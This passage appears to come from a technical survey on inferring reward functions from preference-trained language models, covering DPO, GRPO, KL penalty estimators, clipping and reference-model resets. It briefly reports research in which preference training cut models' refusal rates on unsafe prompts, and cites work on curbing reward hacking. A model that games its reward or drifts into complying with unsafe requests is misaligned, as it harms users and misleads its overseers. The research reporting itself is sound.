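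The idealised figures are probably too high. When all four raters agreed, Chen and colleagues set the minority share to about 0.001, but four unanimous votes are also quite likely if the true split is 80 to 20. At β = 0.1, a minority share of 0.001 gives a log-ratio gap of 69, while an 80 to 20 split gives a gap of 14. The smaller gap would overturn far fewer of the reference's rankings.

Researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B three times each with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily, but at the point of lowest validation loss, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

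The DPO loss falls as the preferred response's odds over the rejected one rise relative to the reference model, whatever those odds were at the start. If the reference makes the rejected response e^c times as likely as the preferred one, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair is at or below −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.693 at the start to 0.127 for a c of 20, or to 0.0067 for a c of 50. The gradient on the pair shrinks in proportion to σ(−m), where m is β times the increase in log-odds over the reference, so when c is large the gradient becomes small long before the ranking changes. In one training pair, the preferred reply was a paragraph of advice about choosing a VPN and the rejected reply was "You're welcome." The reference made the short reply e^457.6 times as likely.

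These results concern the policy's probabilities, whereas inversion uses the change from the reference:

log( π(preferred)/π(rejected) ) = log( π_ref(preferred)/π_ref(rejected) ) + log-ratio gap

A policy can rank two responses wrongly even when the reward extracted from it is correct. With a 75% majority, β = 0.1 and c = 20, the exact optimum raises the preferred response's log-odds by 11. That isn't enough to overcome 20, so the policy still favours the rejected response, although the extracted reward is exactly right. The experiment does suggest that the log-ratio gaps in real models are too small. The idealised policy starts from the same reference and ranks nearly every pair correctly, so wherever it succeeds and the trained model fails, the trained model's gap must be smaller than the idealised policy's. A gap that is too small can still have the right sign, in which case the extracted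 reward ranks the two responses correctly.

Later studies give mixed evidence on how far DPO changes rankings. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, started DPO from deliberately misaligned references and trained on clean data. In many pairs, the preferred response became more likely relative to the rejected one, but progress stalled just before it became the more likely of the two, much as Chen and colleagues would predict. Yang and colleagues also prove that DPO and reinforcement learning have different optima whenever the reference favours rejected responses too strongly. However, that part of the proof counts each pair in only one order, as if the preference were certain, and under that assumption DPO has no finite optimum even with a good reference.

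By contrast, *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports that every ranked-preference method it tested improved the correlation between the model's ordering of responses and the target ordering. Even with a higher correlation, many pairs of responses can still be in the wrong order.

### Likelihood displacement

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both the preferred and the rejected response become less likely. The lost probability then goes to responses that nobody compared. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred responses become less likely on average.

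The researchers produced this effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The last layer of a language model stores a vector for each token, and the update favours tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. This subtraction removes much of what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning, so the remaining direction can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

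A larger experiment had the same outcome. Razin and colleagues generated two replies to each unsafe prompt and trained each model to prefer refusals to compliant replies. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so they used a separate reward model to pick the preferred one. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

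If the Llama figures were the probabilities for a single prompt, the log-ratio would be −0.80 for refusing and +0.96 for complying. An investigator who inverted the model would wrongly conclude that the developers had rewarded compliance, although every label that compared the two favoured refusal.

Razin and colleagues predict which preference pairs cause the problem by computing a score for each pair. They add up the network's internal vectors over the tokens of each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A high score means that the network represents the two responses similarly. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, corrected for response length, prevented the fall in refusals. An investigator who has the preference data can calculate the same score, but not from the two models' probabilities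 alone.

### When the model cannot express the optimum

Even unlimited data and perfect optimisation don't guarantee that answers are ranked correctly. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, consider a model whose weights can't reproduce the KL-regularised optimum. DPO is then misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data. It finds the closest extracted reward that the model can express, measuring closeness by how well the reward predicts people's choices and weighting each pair of answers by how often it appears in the dataset.

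Their example has three responses, D, E and F, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference model gives them equal probability. The trained model has one parameter, θ, which it adds to the logit of D and subtracts from the logit of E. It therefore can't raise both logits together, though D and E both have higher rewards than F. The extracted rewards, measured relative to F, are always βθ for D and −βθ for E. The θ that DPO converges to depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

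| Comparisons in the dataset | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Almost all D against F | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Almost all D against E | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Almost all E against F | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Equal numbers of each | −0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |

If the dataset mostly compares D with F, the best response, E, gets the lowest extracted reward. The trained policy then has a lower expected reward than the reference policy, even though every label came from the true reward. The other mixtures correctly put E first but wrongly rank D below F, so no mixture recovers the full order. To interpret such a model's extracted reward, an investigator would need to know how often the developers compared each pair.

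Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the reward of each response in the training data so that the total can fit the labels even where the model alone can't. A penalty discourages added numbers that would change the policy if they were part of the reward in reinforcement learning. In the example, the added number is 1.5 for both D and E. This leaves −0.5 and 0.5 for the model to fit. These values no longer depend on the mixture of comparisons, and they match what reinforcement learning on the true reward would produce when β is large.

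AuxDPO beat DPO on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro exam questions correctly before training on a general preference dataset, 27.1% after training with DPO, and 39.3% after training with AuxDPO. The theory covers only large β, where the policy stays close to the reference, and in practice the penalty enforces the restriction on the extra numbers only approximately.

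AuxDPO also improves the policy without making it invertible. In the example, the finished model still ranks D below F because the missing 1.5 is in the extra numbers, which aren't part of the model. Reinforcement learning on the true reward would leave the same error, since it trains the same restricted model.

A bigger model would help with D, E and F, but some preferences don't fit any reward. Suppose the log-odds are 1 for preferring A to B, 1 for B to C, and 1 for A to C. The first two comparisons imply a reward gap of 2 between A and C, and the third implies a gap of 1. These preferences rank the answers consistently, but no three rewards reproduce them. Wills and colleagues measure this conflict by adding the log-odds around each triangle of responses, which gives zero exactly when a reward exists. They show that greater capacity can reduce the error caused by a limited model but not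 the error caused by this conflict. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO still has a single optimum for any given reference, preference probabilities and scheme for choosing pairs. The extracted reward is then a compromise between the conflicting comparisons, and it can change with how often each pair appears.

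## Clipped, normalised and approximate KL penalties

Even training that fully converges only reaches the optimum of the objective in the code, which in most training software differs from the one the inversion formula assumes. The software only approximates the KL penalty, and popular algorithms also rescale the reward and limit the size of each update.

### The K1 and K3 estimates

An exact KL would require a sum over every possible response, so software samples responses from the policy and averages some function of the two models' probabilities. Two functions are common:

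K1(y) = log( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

K3(y) = log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1

K1 is the log-ratio whose average defines the reverse KL. K3 adds π_ref/π − 1 to K1. This term averages to zero because Σ_y π·(π_ref/π) = Σ_y π_ref = 1, so both estimates have the correct average. The added term makes K3 less noisy when the two models are close and ensures that K3 is never negative. If a response has become twice as likely as in the reference, K1 is 0.69 and K3 is 0.19, and if it has become half as likely, K1 is −0.69 and K3 is 0.31.

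Software can put either estimate in one of two places. In the reward, it subtracts β times the estimate from the response's score and treats the result as a fixed number. In the loss, the quantity that the optimiser reduces, it adds β times the estimate as a separate term and differentiates it. The placement matters because the policy affects the average in two ways: it determines which responses occur, and its probabilities appear inside the estimate. The product rule gives one term for each:

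∇Σ_y π(y)·K(y) = Σ_y π(y)·K(y)·∇log π(y) + Σ_y π(y)·∇K(y)

Placing the estimate in the reward produces only the first term on the right, and placing it in the loss produces only the second.

For K1, the second term is always zero. The reference is fixed, so ∇K1 = ∇log π, and its average is Σ_y π·∇log π = Σ_y ∇π = 0, because the probabilities always sum to one. K1 in the loss therefore imposes no penalty on average, whatever the β or the reference. K1 in the reward gives the full gradient of the reverse KL, because the term it omits is zero.

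For K3, ∇K3 = (1 − π_ref/π)·∇log π. The 1·∇log π part again averages to zero, which leaves −Σ_y π_ref·∇log π, the gradient of the forward KL. Tang and Munos (2025), who call the forward KL "reverse", show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that this penalty is an accident. It comes entirely from the term π_ref/π − 1, which is added only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any number leaves the estimate's average correct but multiplies the penalty by the same number.

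K3 in the reward gives what remains after subtracting that forward-KL gradient from the full gradient.

| Estimate | Placement | What the average update penalises |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Reverse KL |
| K1 | Loss | Nothing |
| K3 | Reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL |
| K3 | Loss | Forward KL |

Using K3 as a penalty in the reward is dangerous because it is positive even for a response that has become less likely than under the reference model, so the penalty makes that response even less likely. K1 is negative for such a response, so it acts as a bonus and makes the response more likely again.

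A less common estimate, K2, is half the squared log-ratio. Its average differs from the true KL, but *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that using K2 in the loss still gives the exact gradient of the reverse KL.

The table treats a whole response as one action, but most software calculates the estimate for each token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a per-token penalty in the loss ignores how each token changes the text that follows. If an early word leads to a passage that is very unlikely under the reference model, the penalty on that passage does not discourage the early word. Calculating K2 per token in the loss therefore gives only part of the gradient for the whole response.

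### The optimum with K3 in the loss

Suppose that training uses the raw reward and K3 in the loss, and that each response's probability is freely adjustable. At convergence, r − β·(1 − π_ref/π) must be the same for every response, or the policy would still be moving. Averaging over the policy shows that this common value is the mean reward, so

r(y) − mean reward = β·(1 − π_ref(y)/π(y))

This is the correct inversion for K3 in the loss. The right-hand side rises with π/π_ref, so the logarithmic formula still ranks the answers correctly, but it gets the sizes of the gaps between them wrong. As an example, take answers A, B and C with β = 0.5 and rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1.

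| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Policy at convergence | 0.259 | 0.421 | 0.320 |
| Intended reward | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| β·log(π/π_ref), relative to A | 0 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| β·(1 − π_ref/π), relative to A | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The logarithmic formula roughly doubles the gap between B and C, from 0.2 to 0.41. It gets the gap between A and C right, but only by coincidence. If B and C both earned 1, the formula would put them 0.79 above A.

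The error grows as the policy moves away from the reference. K3 in the loss restrains a response in proportion to 1 − π_ref/π, whereas the exact penalty restrains it in proportion to log(π/π_ref). At a log-ratio of 0.1, the two values are 0.095 and 0.1. At a log-ratio of 5, they are 0.99 and 5, and at −5 they are −147 and −5. K3's restraint on a response that has become more likely never exceeds the penalty coefficient β, because 1 − π_ref/π stays below 1.

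Tang and Munos confirmed the different endpoint in simulations with 100 possible answers. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on math problems with β = 0.001. K3 in the loss and the correct gradient reached similar rewards at similar KL, probably because the forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when the policy stays close to the reference. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. These two models started much further apart, and K3 in the loss did little to reduce the reverse KL. An investigator can probably ignore the difference between the two formulas if the trained model is still very close to its reference.

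### Experiments with the four combinations

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They compared each response's reward with the average reward of four other responses to the same problem and did not divide by the standard deviation, so normalisation could not confound the results.

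K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β, in both models. K1 in the loss should have behaved like training with no penalty, and some Qwen runs did. Other Qwen runs became unstable, as did the Llama runs at every β except 0.1. Shah and colleagues suggest that the K1 term, though zero on average, adds noise to each update. In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with K1 in the loss at β = 0.5 and got a run almost indistinguishable from one without a penalty.

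Training was stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but models trained with K1 in the reward scored higher. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6% on two sets of math problems and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the corresponding gains were 16% and 4%. With either method, a smaller β gave higher scores.

By the product rule, using the same estimate in both the reward and the loss should restore the correct gradient. In a further test on Qwen with β = 0.1, K1 and K3 used this way both outperformed K3 in the loss alone.

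These experiments measured test scores, and nobody tried to recover the reward from the trained models. They do show that different implementations of the KL penalty produce noticeably different policies. Shah and colleagues also found that the forward KL stayed lower with K3 in the loss than with K1 in the reward, as the derivation predicts, but they could not explain the difference in scores.

### Where GRPO settles

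GRPO as originally published puts K3 in the loss. It also normalises each response's reward to get the response's advantage, by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out which policies this procedure leaves unchanged. They define the group-relative preference for a response, P(y), as its expected advantage when the rest of the group comes from the same policy. P(y) takes the place of the reward in the condition for K3, so at a stationary policy

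P(y) − mean P = β·(1 − π_ref(y)/π(y))

The left-hand side is the centred group-relative preference. This equation is GRPO's own inversion formula, and it returns a normalised preference instead of the original reward.

Suppose that the reference answers a prompt correctly with probability 0.4, that β is 0.04, and that correct answers earn more than wrong ones. Let p be the trained policy's probability of a correct answer. In a group of two with different rewards, the mean is halfway between them and the standard deviation is half the gap, so the advantages are always +1 and −1. A correct answer gets +1 when its partner is wrong and 0 when both are correct, so P is 1 − p for correct answers. The stationary condition is then

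1 − p = 0.04·(1 − 0.4/p)

and the solution is p = 0.976.

In a very large group, the standard deviation for rewards of 0 and 1 approaches √(p(1 − p)). The advantage of a correct answer is then (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)), or √((1 − p)/p), and solving

√((1 − p)/p) = 0.04·(1 − 0.4/p)

gives p = 0.9994.

Applying the logarithmic formula to these policies gives a reward gap between correct and wrong answers of 0.17 for groups of two and 0.31 for large groups. These values would be the same if correct answers earned 100 instead of 1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward. With a true gap of 1, the KL-regularised optimum would give wrong answers a total probability of about 2 × 10^−11, whereas GRPO leaves them with 0.024 in groups of two and 0.0006 in large groups.

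GRPO's own formula gives a gap of 1 for groups of two and 41.7 for large groups. These are the correct gaps in normalised preference, but we can't recover the original scale from them either. For prompts with more than two reward levels, large groups still preserve the relative sizes of the gaps. Groups of two preserve only which response scored higher, so a small difference in reward counts as much as a large one.

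This analysis assumes that every response's probability is freely adjustable and treats each response as one action. With a penalty on each token, a similar condition applies at each position: β·(1 − π_ref/π) for a token equals the change in expected advantage from choosing it. (GRPO's original formula also divides by response length, which changes the balance again.)

### A separate β for each prompt

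In large groups, multiplying the stationary condition by the standard deviation σ of the reward gives

r(y) − mean reward = β·σ·(1 − π_ref(y)/π(y))

Vojnovic and Yun interpret β·σ as the effective weight of the penalty. For rewards of 0 and 1, σ is 0.5 when the policy is right half the time. It shrinks as the policy becomes more consistent, and at a success rate of p = 0.9994 it is only 0.024. The effective weight is then about 0.001, although the configuration sets β to 0.04.

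This weight depends on the prompt because σ does. The table gives the effective β of the matching KL-regularised optimum for three prompts, all with a reward gap of 1 and a configured β of 0.04.

| Reference's success rate | Extracted gap, groups of two | Effective β | Extracted gap, large groups | Effective β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
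| 90% | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

With groups of two, success on the hardest prompt appears to earn nearly twice as much reward as success on the easiest. With large groups, the differences are smaller and the middle prompt has the lowest extracted gap.

Yao and colleagues describe the same normalisation as a change of objective. For a verifier reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate p, the average update follows ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2·arcsin√p. GRPO therefore maximises 2·arcsin√p instead of p, so an extra percentage point of success counts about five times as much at p = 0.01 or 0.99 as at p = 0.5.

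Normalisation also makes K1 in the reward unsafe if the software subtracts the penalty before dividing by the standard deviation. When all the responses in a group are correct, their rewards differ only in the penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels β, so the penalty acts at full strength however small β is. Yao and colleagues tried this placement on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, and all three runs collapsed. Shah and colleagues got good results with K1 in the reward, but their training did not divide by the standard deviation.

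Yao and colleagues instead add the K1 penalties of the current and later tokens after normalisation. This gives the correct gradient for the penalty on the whole response. But the reward part of the objective is still the arcsine function, so the logarithmic formula would not recover the original reward.

Vojnovic and Yun also consider correcting only one of GRPO's departures from the standard objective. If developers use the exact reverse KL but still divide by the standard deviation, the logarithmic formula returns a gap of exactly 1 for groups of two, whatever the rewards. In large groups with a small β, the optimum puts all probability on the better answer, so the log-ratio has no finite limit. Removing the division as well restores the standard optimum, apart from a factor of 1 − 1/G for groups of size G. With eight responses per group, a true gap of 1 would come out as 0.875.

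### Clipping probability ratios

PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch of responses. To keep the policy from moving too far on old data, they compute the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability under the policy that generated the batch. If the token's advantage is positive and this ratio exceeds 1 + ε, the reward term stops pushing the ratio up. If the advantage is negative and the ratio falls below 1 − ε, the reward term stops pushing it down. A typical ε is 0.2.

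Clipping pulls the policy towards the one that produced the latest batch, whereas the KL penalty pulls it towards the fixed reference. The formula for the KL-regularised optimum contains no clipping, and Vojnovic and Yun leave it out of their analysis because it has no effect when the steps are small enough. It also has no effect with only one update per batch, since every ratio is then exactly 1. One update per batch is the default in Hugging Face's training library TRL, according to its *GRPO Trainer* documentation.

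Clipping does not remove a stationary point, because at a stationary policy the ratios start at 1 and the average update is zero, leaving nothing to clip. But real updates are noisy and finite, so clipping may change the point around which the policy fluctuates. In GRPO, the KL penalty lies outside the clipped part of the objective. Once clipping has switched off the reward term for a token, the penalty continues to pull the token's probability back towards the reference. Over several updates on the same batch, this should leave the policy somewhat closer to the reference than the stationary condition predicts, though how much closer is unknown. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues describe the trade-off between the two restraints as under-explored.

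With a clipping range of ε = 0.2, a token's log-probability can rise by only about 0.18 per batch before clipping removes the reward term's gradient. At that rate, raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 would take roughly 34 batches, however large its reward. Larger moves are possible, because updates to other tokens can push the ratio past the limit. At an early checkpoint, the largest log-ratios may therefore reflect the clipping limit more than the size of the reward.

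Some developers set the limit so loosely that it has little effect. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists an ε of 10 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The lower limit, 1 − 10, is negative, so it never applies, and the upper limit applies only when a token becomes more than eleven times as likely within one batch.

Reusing old responses also changes the penalty itself, because the averages derived above assume that the responses come from the current policy. The software should correct for this by weighting each older response by its probability ratio, but Liu and colleagues report that implementations with the penalty in the loss usually omit the weighting. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what weighting each version of the penalty needs.

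Without the correction, K1 in the loss no longer averages to zero. It lowers the log-probability of responses from the older policy, which pushes the current policy away from the older one regardless of the reference. This may partly explain why Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the loss became more unstable with older samples. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on number puzzles with β = 0.005, using responses from policies up to 20 updates old. Training stayed stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but not with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward or no penalty.

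### Defaults in training libraries

The right inversion formula depends on which GRPO implementation and settings a developer used, because libraries implement GRPO differently and change their settings. In 2025, Vojnovic and Yun gave TRL's default KL coefficient, β, as 0.04. Version 1.4.0 of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* gives the default as 0 and explains that several studies found the KL term unnecessary. When β is 0, TRL doesn't load a reference model, according to Mintlify's *grpo trainer*. To reproduce DeepSeek-R1's penalty, a developer has to set β to 0.001 explicitly.

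According to its documentation, verl version 0.4.0 leaves the KL loss off by default, but users should turn it on for GRPO, with a coefficient of 0.001. The options include K1, K2 and K3, and a user who selects K1 trains without a penalty even though the configuration file lists one. Shah and colleagues report that Prime-RL, another library, seems to have removed its KL loss, while EasyDeL's *grpo config* still lists a β of 0.04.

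Dividing by the standard deviation has lasted longer as a default. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* still lists dividing by each group's standard deviation as the default setting. Users can instead divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which applies the same scale to every prompt, or turn the division off.

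## Reference models that change between training rounds

Many developers train in rounds and change the reference model between rounds, so an investigator has several candidates for π_ref. Even if every round reaches its exact optimum, the extracted reward depends on which candidate the investigator uses in the formula.

### Iterative and online preference optimisation

Ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of response pairs, whereas online preference optimisation collects new pairs during training. In the version Xie and colleagues describe, the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, a person or another model picks the better one, and the pair joins the dataset. Training with DPO on the enlarged dataset then produces the next policy. Iterative preference optimisation follows the same cycle but collects a large batch of pairs each time, so it has fewer rounds.

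Collecting new preference pairs doesn't by itself change the reference model. Xie and colleagues ran three rounds of iterative DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and kept the supervised model as the reference throughout. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instruction following, rose from 9.1 to 23.3 after the first round and 27.3 after the third. The supervised model is the right reference for inverting any of these policies. If every round had reached the optimum for the same reward, the three policies would be identical, and inverting the third with the second as its reference would give a reward of zero for every response.

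New samples also don't guarantee that every good answer gets a label. Xie and colleagues construct a problem with two answers in which the reference rarely gives the better one. With β = 0.01, online DPO can miss the better answer for more than 130,000 rounds, and that answer's log-ratio then contains no information about the labellers' preferences. Their remedy adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses sampled from the reference. This encourages exploration, but it also changes the log-ratios in a way that doesn't reflect the labellers' preferences.

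### The telescoping identity

Now suppose that each round's policy becomes the reference for the next. Call the starting model π_0 and the policy after round t π_t, and let round t use reward r_t and penalty weight β_t. If the round reaches its optimum,

log(π_t/π_{t−1}) = r_t/β_t − a constant for each prompt

Adding up the rounds cancels every intermediate policy, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator:

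log(π_T/π_0) = r_1/β_1 + r_2/β_2 + … + r_T/β_T − a constant for each prompt

This is the telescoping identity. In the example with answers A, B and C and rewards 0, 1 and 1, four exact rounds at β = 2 give the policies below. The last two columns use β = 2 in the formula.

| Round | A | B | C | Extracted gap between B and A, previous policy as reference | Same gap, first model as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
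| 1 | 0.476 | 0.393 | 0.131 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.356 | 0.483 | 0.161 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.251 | 0.562 | 0.187 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.169 | 0.623 | 0.208 | 1 | 4 |

The final policy is the one that a single round at β = 0.5 would produce. An investigator who has only the first and last models and knows that β was 2 can't distinguish four rounds with a reward gap of 1 from one round with a gap of 4. Knowing the number of rounds resolves the ambiguity, as long as the reward stayed the same across rounds.

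Repeated rounds of DPO exaggerate how much raters agreed when each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. If 75% of raters prefer one response, one round trained to convergence gives an implied reward gap of 1.1 between the two responses. Four such rounds on the same preferences give a gap of 4.4 measured against the first reference model, the same gap a 98.8% majority would produce in one round.

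Updating the reference between rounds can also reduce the error caused by K3 in the loss, because each round moves the policy only a short way from its reference. When A, B and C had rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, inverting one run at β = 0.5 put B and C above A by 0.59 and 1.00. Inverting four rounds at β = 2 against the first model, with the effective β of 0.5, gave 0.75 and 0.99.

The identity equates ten exact rounds at β = 0.1 with one round at 0.01. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a Mistral 7B model with single runs at both values. The extracted reward ranked 71.8% of validation pairs correctly at 0.1 and 75.1% at 0.01, while the policy's own probabilities ranked 49.5% and 60.5% correctly. Repeated rounds might therefore overturn more of the reference's rankings than one round, with little change in how well the extracted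 reward ranks responses. This has a limit, since their Tulu 2 model degenerated at β = 0.005.

### When the reward changes between rounds

Developers often change the reward between rounds, for example by retraining the reward model on new labels. Suppose they find a fault in answer B after three rounds and penalise B in the fourth, with β still at 2. The extracted rewards below are relative to A.

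| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in rounds 1 to 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward in round 4 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Extracted reward, round 3 policy as reference | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Extracted reward, first model as reference | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The formula returns the latest reward if the reference is the round 3 policy, and the sum of all four rewards if it is the first model. Dividing that sum by four gives averages of 0, 0.5 and 1, which no round used as its reward. These averages rank B above A, the reverse of their order under the developers' latest reward. The sum describes how the whole process changed the model, but it is a poor guide to what the developers wanted at the end.

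Rewards from rounds with a smaller β get more weight. If round 4 had used β = 0.5, its reward would have had four times the weight, and B would have finished with a lower log-ratio than A.

The result would also be different if the first model had remained the reference throughout. Training to the optimum in round 4 would then have erased the effect of the first three rounds, because an exact optimum reflects earlier rewards only if the reference has changed. With the first model as the reference, the formula would return 0, −1 and 1.

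### Replacing the reference during DPO

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) presents trust region DPO (TR-DPO), which updates the reference model while DPO is running. The hard version copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. The soft version moves the reference's weights a fraction α of the way towards the policy's weights after every step.

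The motivation for updating the reference is that the DPO loss flattens as the gap m between the preferred and rejected responses grows. A hard update returns m to zero, so the gradient is large again. For a single pair on which every label agrees, the gap under a fixed reference follows m + exp(m) = 1 + k·t and reaches 4.6 at k·t = 100. With three evenly spaced hard updates, a run of the same length ends with a gap of 12.5 against the first model and 3.1 against the last reference.

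Gorbatovski and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge. After supervised training, a Llama 3 8B base model had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 18.2% with DPO, 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates. They took the DPO figure from another paper, whose set-up they had copied. Results with Pythia models on a dialogue dataset were less consistent. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, soft updates won 42.4% of comparisons and DPO won 32.4%, but with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, soft updates won 35.0% and DPO won 40.6%. The remaining comparisons were ties.

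The runs with an updated reference model moved further from the supervised model, as the identity predicts. But they also produced better responses than DPO at the same KL divergence from the supervised model, and Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that lowering β is no substitute for updating the reference. If every round had reached its exact optimum, lowering β would have produced the same policies.

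### Slowly averaged references

Soft updates have an exact counterpart if the reference averages log-probabilities instead of weights. Measure the distance from the first model in units of r/β. An exact round puts the policy one unit beyond the current reference. The update then moves the reference a fraction α of the way to the policy, which is α units. After k updates, the reference is αk units from the first model, and the next policy satisfies

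log(π/π_0) = (1 + αk)·r/β − a constant for each prompt

Setting α = 1 gives hard replacement, and setting α = 0 keeps the reference fixed. Suppose α = 0.6, β = 2, the true gap is 1 and there are three reference updates. The extracted gap is then 2.8 against the first model, 1 against the averaged reference and 0.6 against the previous policy. Comparing against the previous policy gives the correct scale under hard replacement, but not here.

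TR-DPO's soft updates depart from this calculation because they average the weights of two networks. Averaging the weights would be the same as averaging the log-probabilities, up to a constant, only if the network's logits were linear in its weights. The approximation is best when the two networks' weights are close, and Gorbatovski and colleagues note that both networks start from the same weights.

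TR-DPO also updates the reference after every step, long before the policy can reach an optimum. In reward training with exact mirror steps and η = 0.1, β = 0.5 and α = 0.6, the reference follows the policy so closely that the extracted gap against it settles at about 0.03 instead of 1. The policy moves 97% as fast as it would with no penalty. Inverting such a run against its true, current reference would therefore make a strong reward look negligible.

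### Resets in long reinforcement learning runs

Reinforcement learning with a fixed reference can stall as the policy moves away from it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a remedy, prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), which periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimiser's stored state.

NVIDIA's 2025 report *Scaling Up RL* discloses such resets for a released model, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B. Training took eight successive runs with β = 0.0001. NVIDIA reset the reference model before run 2, after scores had begun to fall, and twice more during runs 6 and 7. The rewards also changed, because NVIDIA added instruction-following tasks in run 3 and a penalty in run 4 for responses that failed to end properly.

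The starting and final models are public, so anyone can calculate the total log-ratio, but it combines different amounts of training for different tasks. If every run had contributed equally, the log-ratio would reflect six runs of training for success on an instruction-following task and eight for success on a maths problem, so the same reward gap would look 25% smaller on the instruction-following task. The published β doesn't help determine the scale, because runs with such a small penalty stop far short of the optimum.

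NVIDIA found that resetting the reference model restored progress, but it also cleared the optimiser's state, so its results don't isolate the effect of the reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a more controlled comparison. The table shows how often a separate "gold" reward model rated each model's summaries above the dataset's reference summaries.

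| Model | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference model improved GRPO in three of the four models, while moving the reference in DPO made little difference. On a general instruction dataset, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference at one of three model sizes and worse at the other two.

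The researchers also kept the first model as the reference and lowered the penalty to β/i in round i. This schedule has the same optimum as resetting the reference after every round, by the telescoping identity. It did better than a constant β but worse than resetting. Real rounds evidently don't end at their exact optima, so dividing the total log-ratio by the number of rounds gives only a rough estimate of the reward.

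How much the reference matters also depends on the algorithm. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared a fixed reference with one refreshed every 160 or 320 updates. Fixing the reference lowered accuracy by 13.6 points for the paper's own method, GGPO, and by 3.6 points for a related method, AGRO, but GRPO scored about the same either way. GGPO and AGRO use the reference to set their training targets, whereas GRPO uses it only in an added penalty.

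These two papers from 2026 give update schedules for experiments, not for released assistants. Some developers have no schedule to disclose because they have dropped the KL penalty. The paper on gradient regularisation cites the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples.

### Nash methods

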